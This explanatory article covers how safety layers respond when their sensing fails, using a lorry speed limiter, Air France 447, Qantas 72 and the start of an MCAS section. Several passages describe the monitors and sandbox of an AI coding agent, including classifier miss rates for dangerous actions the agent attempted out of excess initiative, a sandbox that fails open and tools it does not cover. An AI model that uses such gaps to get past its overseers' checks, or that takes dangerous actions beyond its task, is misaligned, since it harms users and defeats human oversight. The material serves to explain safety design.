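# What a safety layer should do when its own sensing becomes unreliable

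## What is a safety layer, and what happens when its sensors fail?

A safety layer is a component, separate from the system doing a task, that warns, limits or overrides that system to prevent harm. Aircraft, cars and AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands on a computer) have safety layers. The primary controller is the pilot, driver, program or AI model whose actions the layer checks. Chemical plants have an older version, the safety instrumented system, which NIST's *SIS* glossary entry describes as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that take a process to a safe state when preset conditions are violated. The sensors come first in that chain, and they can fail while the plant, aircraft or agent keeps running.

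*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of a safety layer. The primary controller requests an action, u_des. The safety layer takes that request and the state of the system, x (position, speed, altitude and so on), and outputs the action that reaches the machine, u_act. It must keep the state within set limits and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as it can. A correctly designed safety layer does this whatever the primary controller requests, so nobody has to verify the primary controller, even if it is a neural network or an exhausted pilot.

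A safety layer is vulnerable to errors in the state x. The basic version of the mathematics assumes that the layer has the true state, but a real layer has only measurements, and if they are wrong it enforces the limits on the wrong numbers. The error can matter a good deal because the layer has to look ahead. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and is 50 metres from a wall can stop in time from at most √(2 × 8 × 50) ≈ 28 m/s, or about 102 km/h. If its distance sensor reads 100 metres instead, the same formula permits 144 km/h.

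### Monitors and envelope enforcers

Safety layers come in two kinds. A monitor evaluates what it observes, then raises an alarm or blocks an action. An envelope enforcer keeps a system inside fixed limits, such as a maximum angle, speed or spend, or a set of permissions.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 that had both a monitor, which warns the pilot, and an enforcer, which takes control. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The monitor played a recorded voice calling "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The enforcer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), projects the aircraft's path against a map of the terrain. It rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered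 the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a car's intelligent speed assistance system to tell the driver the speed limit. The system must also have either a warning function, which alerts a driver who exceeds the limit, or a speed control function, which tries to hold the car at or below it.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has both a monitor and an enforcer. The monitor is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The enforcer is a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system puts around shell commands. The user sets which files and network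 domains those commands can reach, and the boundary applies regardless of what the commands are for. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* makes the same distinction between permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before acting, and the sandbox, which limits what an action can reach once it runs.

A safety layer is often less separate from the system it protects than the definition suggests. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Introduction*, their lecture slides on safety-critical systems, that engineers sometimes install the safety system inside the protected one. The two may then share wiring, power or a sensor.

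### A speed limiter that reads zero

A lorry's speed limiter is one of the simplest envelope enforcers. The United Nations (1992) set common approval rules for such devices in Regulation No. 89. Suppose a limiter is set to 90 km/h and has a single speed sensor, which counts pulses from a turning shaft. The limiter passes the driver's throttle command through unchanged below 90 km/h, and at 90 it cuts fuel until the speed stops rising.

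The lorry is doing 88 km/h on a motorway when the wire to the sensor breaks. No pulses arrive, so the measured speed is zero. That is below the 90 km/h limit, so the limiter passes every throttle command, and the lorry can go as fast as its engine allows. Nothing else changes, and the driver may not notice for hours.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a separate term for each step in this chain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out these terms. The broken wire is a fault, meaning an abnormal condition. The gap between the measured zero and the true 88 is an error. When the limiter stops limiting, that is a failure, meaning the end of an intended behaviour.

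This limiter fails in the dangerous direction because of its choice of sensor. Los Alamos National Laboratory's engineering standards call for a "reverse action" sensor wherever a high value is the unsafe one. Its signal falls as the quantity rises, so a dead wire looks like danger and trips the protection. A pulse counter's signal rises with the quantity, so a dead wire looks safe. The laboratory adds that the choice can be harder than it looks, as with a thermistor, a temperature sensor whose resistance drops as it warms. A short circuit in a thermistor looks like extreme heat, but a broken wire looks like extreme cold.

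### The ways sensing fails

Here x[k] is the true value at moment k and y[k] is the sensor's reading. Most sensing failures can be described by how y[k] relates to x[k], though the last three below have more to do with what caused the failure.

- Missing: no y[k] arrives. A spending cap on an AI service cannot read its record of what the user has already spent.
- Frozen: y[k] stays at an old value s. In 2008 water froze inside the angle-of-attack sensors of an Airbus A320 on a test flight off the French coast, and they stopped following the aircraft's movements.
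- Biased: y[k] = x[k] + d, where the offset d is constant or grows slowly. A lorry with tyres 4% larger than the limiter assumes is really doing 93.6 km/h when it reads 90.
- Delayed: y[k] = x[k − n], a correct value from n moments ago. At 30 m/s, a position that arrives a tenth of a second late is three metres out.
- Outside the conditions it was built for: a camera in perfect order cannot read a speed sign through thick fog.
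- Deliberately falsified: a transmitter imitates satellite signals and a drone computes the wrong position. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) lists this GPS spoofing among the faults it models.
- Failing together with its backups: ice blocks several airspeed probes at once, as on Air France 447 in 2009. This is a common-cause failure, one cause that disables several supposedly independent sensors or checks.

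*Tureis* (2026), on sensor faults in smart homes, makes a coarser division into fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, and non-fail-stop faults, which leave it producing wrong data. Even a fail-stop fault can be hard to notice. On the lorry, a dead pulse counter sends no pulses, and neither does a working one when the lorry is parked, so the limiter reads the fault as an ordinary speed of zero.

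A broken wire can be repaired, but a camera in fog may pass every electrical test, and replacing it will not help. As Possenti and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The European Commission expects the second kind of problem with speed assistance. Its regulation mentions missing, vandalised and manipulated signs as well as bad weather, so it leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

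Safety layers for AI agents have their own versions of sensor failure. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers missing inputs, outdated decisions, records that someone has replaced or made unreliable, and actions that happen outside the controller's view. The layer can miss those actions even when every sensor is working. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar limit, since it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files.

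### Two opposite errors

A safety layer that acts on a false reading can intervene against a danger that does not exist, or withdraw protection when somebody needs it. If the lorry's speed reading jumps to 130 km/h while the true speed is 70, the limiter cuts power, perhaps halfway through overtaking. If the reading drops to zero, the limiter no longer restricts the lorry's speed.

Control engineers use the terms false alarm and missed detection. In the process industries, an unnecessary intervention is called a nuisance trip. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a relay that opens and shuts down a plant when nothing is wrong.

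Whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse depends on the setting. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way delays passengers by only a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms in order never to miss a person. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. False alarms can also defeat the third aim, because pilots who stop trusting the system may turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when there is no danger, would probably be enough to make pilots do so.

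Reducing one error usually increases the other, even while every input is sound. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures from March 2026 for a classifier that works in two stages. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that the agent had attempted out of excess initiative. With a slower second stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged, the harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4% and the dangerous ones missed rose to 17%. (Only 52 dangerous actions lie behind those miss rates, so they are rough.)

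A failed sensor makes the trade-off harder because the layer must also determine whether to rely on its input. For the lorry, accepting the zero reading has the same effect on the road as switching the limiter off, but a limiter that has detected the fault can alert someone.

### Six possible responses

Detecting a sensor failure requires a health check, a test of whether a sensor or other input can currently be trusted. Hobbs and colleagues mention two simple ones: watching for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is still running, and checking that values are reasonable. The lorry's reading fails the second check because going from 88 km/h to zero in a tenth of a second would take a deceleration of about 244 m/s², about 25 times gravity.

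Once the limiter detects that its sensing has become unreliable, it needs a fallback, which is an action or simpler controller that takes over when normal operation can no longer be trusted. There are six broad kinds of fallback.

| Response | What the limiter does | What the lorry can then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue on an estimate | Works out the speed from engine speed and gear, and limits as before | Travel at up to about 90 km/h, while the estimate holds |
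| Tighten the limits | Holds the estimated speed to 85 km/h | Stay under 90 km/h even if the estimate is 5% too low |
| Reduce the primary controller's authority | Caps the throttle at, say, 40%, whatever the speed | Keep moving, slowly uphill and perhaps above 90 km/h on a descent |
| Hand over to a person | Lights a warning and leaves the driver to keep to the limit | Travel at any speed the driver chooses |
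| Stop | Cuts the engine to idle | Coast to a standstill, wherever that happens to be |
| Switch off | Passes every throttle command | Travel as fast as the engine allows |

The estimate in the first row is simple arithmetic. If the engine turns 2.7 times for each turn of the wheels and the tyres have a radius of half a metre, 1,260 engine revolutions a minute correspond to 88 km/h. Pressing the clutch disconnects the engine from the wheels, so the car's speed can no longer be estimated this way.

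A throttle cap needs no speed reading, and car makers use something like it in the limp-home modes that let a faulty car reach a garage. Limp-home is a degraded mode, a defined way of operating with fewer functions or protections after a fault. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar tightening of limits for AI agents, using policies that become stricter under uncertainty or suspected attack.

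Handing control to a person depends on that person having reliable information and knowing about the handover. If the same sensor feeds the speedometer, the driver's dial also reads zero. A driver who thinks the limiter is still working is in mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in. Claude Code also hands control to the user when auto mode is unavailable at the start of a session. The session begins in Manual mode, and the user approves most actions one by one.

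A minimal risk manoeuvre is a stop that an automated vehicle makes by itself because it can no longer drive normally. The lorry's limiter can't steer or sense the road, so it can only perform a crude version of this manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS is designed to switch off when any subsystem that supports an automatic recovery fails, and its requirements forbid a recovery while the failure lasts. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a failed navigation unit, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Once the fault clears, Auto GCAS has to leave its failed mode.

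A real design can combine these responses, for instance by running on the estimate for a minute and then capping the throttle.

### Fail open, fail closed and fail-operational

Engineers classify these choices by what happens to the primary controller's actions when the check fails. A layer that fails open lets the actions through, while one that fails closed blocks them. A fail-operational layer keeps performing its safety function after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. For the lorry, switching off the limiter is failing open, cutting the engine is failing closed, and limiting based on the estimate is fail-operational. The throttle cap falls between failing open and failing closed, since the driver keeps some of the power and the limiter keeps some of its effect.

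One product can fail open in some cases and closed in others. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start because a software package is missing, it fails open by default and commands run without it. An administrator can change a setting so that the program exits instead. Auto mode fails closed: when its classifier is overloaded or times out, the action does not run. The spending cap also fails closed. Anthropic's list of Claude Code error messages explains that if the cap's records are unreadable, the request is blocked as a precaution. This is almost the same situation as the lorry's, with a limit but no measurement to compare against it, but here the designers chose the opposite outcome.

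A safety layer that fails closed can still cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a framework for governing robots that halts all actions if its governing layer crashes, and acknowledges that this may itself cause failures in time-critical work. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) lists delayed medical care and denied service among the harms a fail-closed policy can cause. Stopping can also be physically dangerous, as when a lorry loses power on a level crossing.

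Fail-operational designs avoid that choice while they work, but they need a second source of information. The lorry has one speed sensor, so its only possible second source is the engine. If the engine's sensor shares a connector with the broken speed sensor, a loose plug cuts off both signals.

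## What went wrong on Air France 447?

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, measured its airspeed with three separate systems, each with its own probe and computer. All three gave false readings within about five seconds, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped their protection against stalling. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. The ice had cleared from the last probe about a minute after the first one failed, and the engines and control surfaces worked throughout.

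The fullest account of the flight is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority. The BEA recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, 23 months after the crash. It investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame or liability.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

When an A330 pilot moves the side-stick, computers convert the movement into positions for the control surfaces, using rules called control laws. Normal law includes a full envelope enforcer. Alternate and direct law are degraded modes that the computers switch to after certain faults.

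| Law | What the stick commands | Protections that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Load factor in pitch, rate of roll | Pitch and bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | The same as in normal law | Load factor, and sometimes weaker speed protections |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor in pitch, but the ailerons and spoilers directly in roll | Load factor, and sometimes weaker speed protections |
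| Alternate 2B (flight 447) | The same as in alternate 2 | Load factor only |
| Direct | The position of each control surface | None |

Load factor is the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity. Angle of attack, which matters most here, is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle the wing stalls, meaning the air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. In normal law the computers hold the angle below the critical value, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot keeps the stick fully back.

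In alternate and direct law, a monitor replaces that limit. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound. Preventing a stall then depends on the pilot hearing the warning, believing it and lowering the nose.

At cruising altitude and Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound), the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold, according to the BEA. The A330 measured this angle with three sensors but did not display it to the pilots.

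### How the computers checked the airspeed

Each airspeed probe is a Pitot tube, which faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers compare this with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the speed. If ice crystals collect in the tube faster than its heater can clear them, the measured pressure drops and so does the computed speed. In the BEA's example, icing on an A330 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 lowers the computed Mach number to 0.3. The indicated speed falls from 272 knots to 97. The indicated altitude also falls by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it.

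The flight control computers apply these rules to the three speeds:

1. Use the median of the three.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, reject it and use the average of the remaining pair.
3. If the remaining pair then differ too much from each other, reject both and change to alternate 2 law.
4. Separately, if the speed produced by this voting falls by more than 30 knots in one second, change to alternate 2 law.

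Suppose one probe ices up and the readings are 272, 272 and 97 knots. The computers reject the 97 and keep using 272. If a second probe ices up later, the remaining readings are 272 and 97, and the third rule applies. If two probes ice up together, the readings become 272, 97 and 97. The median is then 97, so the two bad probes outvote the good one, which is a general weakness of voting. The fourth rule catches this case because the voted speed drops by 175 knots almost at once.

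On flight 447, the speed readings from systems 1 and 2 fell within about a second and a half of each other, and system 3's followed at 2:10:07 (all times are UTC). The BEA attributes the change of flight control law to the check for sudden drops, which is meant to detect several blocked probes. The health check therefore worked quickly, and the problem was how the aircraft responded to the result.

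The controls stayed in alternate 2B until the end of the flight, although the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

### From the first alarm to the stall warning

The captain had left for his rest period eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left-hand seat was 37 and had 4,479 hours.

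At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. A gust rolled the aircraft to the right, and the pilot flying took over, moving the stick to the left and back. The stick now moved the ailerons directly, which he was not used to at high altitude, and he overcorrected from side to side. He needed to do almost nothing to control pitch. When the BEA simulated the flight without his inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left but its pitch and altitude barely changed. With his inputs, the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the climb rate reached 7,000 feet per minute.

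Nobody knows why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The BEA suggests he may first have reacted to the false 300-foot loss of altitude on his display. He was also startled, and he had wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time before the autopilot disconnected. These are inferences from his stick movements and a voice recording on which he never said what he was trying to do.

The stall warning sounded in two short bursts within nine seconds of the disconnection, but it should have lasted longer. The warning triggers at a smaller angle of attack when the aircraft is flying faster, and its threshold is set using the highest valid Mach number of the three. With all three probes blocked, even the highest was far too low. The threshold probably jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the true angle, and the warning stopped. The warning had replaced the stall protection but relied on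 the same probes whose blockage had caused the protection to drop out, so both layers of safety failed from a common cause.

At 2:10:16 the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". He had identified both problems in eleven seconds. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automatic aids and set a known pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it.

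The aircraft's central message screen gave the crew little help. It listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. No message stated that the measured speeds disagreed, although several computers had detected the disagreement. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could lead a crew to suppose that flying too fast was the main danger. The copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but no messages appeared in that exercise. The BEA believes the stream of messages on the actual flight made the problem harder to recognise.

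The flight director added a misleading instruction. It displays a pair of green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display to show which way to steer. The bars vanish when the computers no longer have two valid speeds, but the system stays switched on, and the bars return automatically about a second after two speeds agree again. The autopilot and automatic thrust, by contrast, come back only when a pilot presses a button. On flight 447 the bars came and went several times. From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate of climb. They returned at 2:10:47 with a target of 1,400 feet per minute, and four seconds later, as the sustained stall warning began, they showed a command to raise the nose slightly more.

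The cockpit was also noisy. An altitude alert, a chord that sounds when the aircraft leaves its selected height, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The stall warning sounded for about two of those seconds. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed a button that was lit amber. The BEA thinks he may have been trying to silence the chord, but the button that would have done so was the unlit one right beside it.

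During those 46 seconds, the more experienced copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. His colleague then switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch lengthened the time that the pilot flying had no valid speed.

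### Why the stall warning went silent

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned at about 2:11:42, at almost the same moment the warning stopped. By then the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute and its angle of attack was passing 40 degrees.

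The stall warning stopped because the computers had rejected the data it depends on. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the readings from all three angle-of-attack sensors as invalid, and the stall warning cannot work without them. This rule prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow for the sensors to measure properly.

Flight 447 was still moving quickly when its measured speed fell below 60 knots. The last recorded values show a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, these combine to a speed of √(107² + 108²) ≈ 152 knots. Pitot tubes are built to face the airflow, but the air was coming from far below the nose, so the probes read too low again, this time with no ice in them. The computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings just when they were most alarming.

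As a result, the stall warning sounded when the pilot lowered the nose and stopped when the pilot raised it. Lowering the nose made the airflow meet the probes more squarely, so the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the angle-of-attack readings became valid again. Those readings were still far above the threshold, which set off the warning. A pilot going by the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, caused the stall and that raising it ended the stall.

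The stall warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. The BEA found that on at least two of those occasions the pilot flying responded by pulling the nose up, after which the warning stopped. This correlation cannot prove that he was following the sound.

The cut-off probably did not cause the crash by itself. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, and the BEA judges that it was "doubtless already too late" to recover by the time the warning became intermittent. The cut-off may have mattered more for the captain, who entered the cockpit when the aircraft was falling fast and the stall warning kept stopping and starting, and who never identified the stall.

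### Did the pilot flying know that the protection had gone?

The BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying was not fully aware of the change to alternate law or of what it implied. His colleague had called out "alternate law", and the main displays should have shown a red flag and amber crosses to mark the loss of protection. He may still have held the common belief among pilots that this aircraft could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

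The evidence for this is indirect. He never mentioned the stall warning or the heavy shaking that comes with a stall. He set full thrust, held the nose at around 12 degrees, and then asked "I'm in TOGA, right?" (TOGA is the full-thrust setting for take-off or an abandoned landing.) The BEA says he may have been unsure where he had put the levers, or may not have understood why full thrust had failed to stop the warning. Full thrust at that nose angle resembles the stall procedure for take-off, but at 37,500 feet the engines had too little reserve power for it to work.

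The feel of the stick would not have corrected him either. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed decay must pull harder and harder to hold the nose up. In alternate 2B, the computers keep adjusting the tailplane to deliver the load factor the pilot commands with the stick, so he doesn't need to pull harder. The tailplane moved from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 in about a minute and stayed there.

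There are other explanations for what he did. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had linked shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalling, though on an A330 only a stall produces it. He may have been following the flight director. Or he may not have noticed the stall warning, since people under a heavy workload can miss even loud alarms.

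These explanations are compatible, and a pilot who was sure that the aircraft could not stall would have had more reason to think the shaking came from flying too fast. Mode confusion is plausible, but the recordings can't confirm it.

### Crew error, design and training

The pilots' nose-up inputs directly caused the stall. Their instruments had failed for about a minute at most, and without those inputs the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude.

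The BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same as the pilots of flight 447. As evidence, it studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. One loss lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits of speed and angle. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

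Most crews did not pull up into a stall. But there was no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The stall warning activated in nine of the cases. In a wider set of 17 events, many crews considered the warning inconsistent with the situation.

Another incident, on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, resembled the accident more closely. After at least two of the aircraft's probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its initial altitude.

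On this evidence, the long climb and the failure to react to 54 seconds of stall warning were specific to flight 447. Failing to apply the procedure and doubting the stall warning were common to many crews, which points to problems with the design and the training. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at around 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the warning was coming.

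Crew organisation also played a part. The captain had left without formally naming a deputy or giving instructions for the stormy region ahead, and had implicitly put the less experienced copilot in charge. The more experienced copilot gradually took the lead but never formally took command.

More broadly, the BEA criticizes the assumptions about how pilots would respond. Regulators had given a total loss of airspeed information a severity rating of "major" because they expected pilots to steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem quickly and then apply the procedure. But pilots who fail to steady the aircraft have no attention left for the diagnosis, and without a diagnosis they never reach the procedure. The BEA calls this dependence between the steps a "common failure mode".

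That argument is persuasive, and it applies to any safety layer that falls back on a person. The A330's designers counted the crew as a separate line of defence, but the event that removed the stall protection also gave the crew false speeds, a misleading flight director and many alarms. The airlines, Airbus and the regulators already had reports of crews not using the procedure, but they had treated having the procedure as enough to control the risk because no aircraft had yet strayed far from its path.

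### What the BEA recommended and what changed

The BEA issued 41 recommendations in all, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. Several concerned what the aircraft had displayed or failed to display. It asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to:

- study a dedicated warning for the crew when the computers detect a fault such as blocked probes;
- review whether the flight director should return without a pilot's action, and make it disappear or give suitable orders during a stall warning;
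- determine when a visual signal should accompany the spoken stall warning;
- review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low.

The BEA recommended that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration evaluate whether aircraft should have an angle-of-attack display for pilots. It also wanted pilots to practise flying in every degraded control law, flying by hand near a stall at high altitude, and responding to scenarios that surprise them.

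Most of the changes made by July 2012 were to the probes and the training. Air France fitted a newer probe model to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished the replacement by 11 June. EASA then banned the older model from A330s and A340s and allowed no more than one of the newer ones per aircraft, so Air France replaced all but one probe on each aircraft with another manufacturer's, and later replaced the remaining one too. The airline also added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall.

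In December 2010 EASA also told crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such an event until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. Two blocked probes can give matching speeds that are far too low, and an autopilot using them could pitch the aircraft dangerously.

EASA's test pilots repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. The BEA was not convinced that the rating assumed realistic pilot behaviour. The simulator test could not resolve this, because the test pilots knew the failure was coming and surprise was a large part of what went wrong on Flight 447.

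### The court rulings

The criminal case took 17 years to reach a conviction. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, and a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), prosecutors appealed the acquittal.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). RTTNews reported that the court cited failures to address known safety risks. The French airline pilots' union SNPL welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

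The court emphasised the companies' role far more than the BEA did, whose list of causes repeatedly cites the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. But the two bodies were answering different questions. A company can be criminally liable for leaving pilots unprepared for a known hazard even if better flying would have saved the aircraft.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the verdict, says the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutors' own submissions. Air France noted that its criminal liability had twice been ruled out. As Airways explains, the Court of Cassation will consider whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, and it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another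 trial. It will not re-examine the facts of the crash. It does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

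## What if the safety layer trusts a bad reading?

On Air France 447, the computers detected bad data and withdrew a protection the crew turned out to need. A safety layer can also make the opposite mistake, by accepting bad data and acting on it. The flight computers of another Airbus A330 did this twice in three minutes, nearly eight months before that crash.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, in clear weather with no turbulence, when its nose suddenly dropped without any command from the pilots. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

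The nose pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizontal, which threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he regained control. A second, smaller drop came less than three minutes after the first. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first drop.

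The bad data came from one of three air data inertial reference units, boxes that process sensor signals and send the results to the rest of the aircraft. Two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 began sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) for every quantity it handled. It was probably labeling the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked its false angle-of-attack values as valid, so the flight computers had to detect the errors themselves.

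In those two minutes the pilots heard false warnings of stalling and of flying too fast, and the captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated. Switching off the air data half of unit 1 would have prevented the drop, but the pilots received no message instructing them to do so. The only fault message about the unit concerned its other half, which measures the aircraft's motion. The ATSB concluded that a crew could not reasonably be expected to work out the right action in the time available.

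### How two spikes passed the filter

For most quantities, including airspeed, the A330's flight computers used the median of the three units' values. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the nose, while 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the one that is nearer the truth. Airbus therefore used a different procedure:

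1. Use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast it can change.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differs too much from the median of all three, ignore the current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays too far from the median for more than one second, reject the unit that sent it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, with no limit on the change and no comparison with sensor 3. Then return to step 1.

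The flaw was in the fourth step. If one spike lasted less than a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers accepted the second spike as good data. A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the computers checked again, and a lasting error did no harm because the third step removed the unit.

On flight 72, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees. Their average is about 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing stalls. In response, the stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a second function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 more. The captain's stick had no effect for the roughly 1.8 seconds that those commands were active.

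A larger error would have done less damage. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, which would have taken a spike of about 58 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law and dropped the stall protection's share of the command.

Little of the aircraft's ample redundancy helped here. Each of the three main flight computers had two channels that checked each other, and Airbus had separate teams write each channel's software. Both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same flaw. The channels disagreed briefly during the first drop, because they sampled the data at slightly different moments, and the aircraft passed control of the elevators to a second computer. That computer used the same procedure and commanded the second drop.

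Airbus wrote this procedure in the early 1990s to replace an earlier one that caused a problem in flight tests. None of its reviews, simulations or safety assessments covered repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and neither Airbus nor the maker of the unit had ever seen a unit fail that way. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on the same aircraft in 2006, with no reported effect on the plane's flight path. Flight 72 was the only such case in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the range that certification guidance accepts for a failure of this severity. The ATSB still considered the flaw a significant threat to safety. One of its lessons for designers is to test how a system handles all sorts of input in each of its modes, and particularly when it switches between them.

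The ATSB (2011) describes the redesign in a separate record of the safety issue. The computers still average sensors 1 and 2, but Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added checks for disagreement among the three sensors and for a reading that jumps about. A unit that fails these checks stays rejected for the rest of the flight, and its data can no longer set off false stall warnings.

The new software took time, so within eight days of the accident Airbus gave crews an interim procedure. They were to switch off both halves of the unit if the fault message for its motion-sensing half appeared. On 27 December 2008 a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The crew switched off its air data half after 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop.

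### MCAS acted repeatedly on one sensor

The false commands on Flight 72 ended by themselves after a couple of seconds. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading could last the whole flight, and the system that used it could act repeatedly.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moves the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack is high. It works only in manual flight with the flaps up. Unlike the A330's stall protection, MCAS was designed to give the column the right feel, but both systems can push the nose down against the pilot's wishes because of an angle-of-attack reading.

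A review of the aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA (2020), describes three properties of the original design that were dangerous in combination:

- MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.
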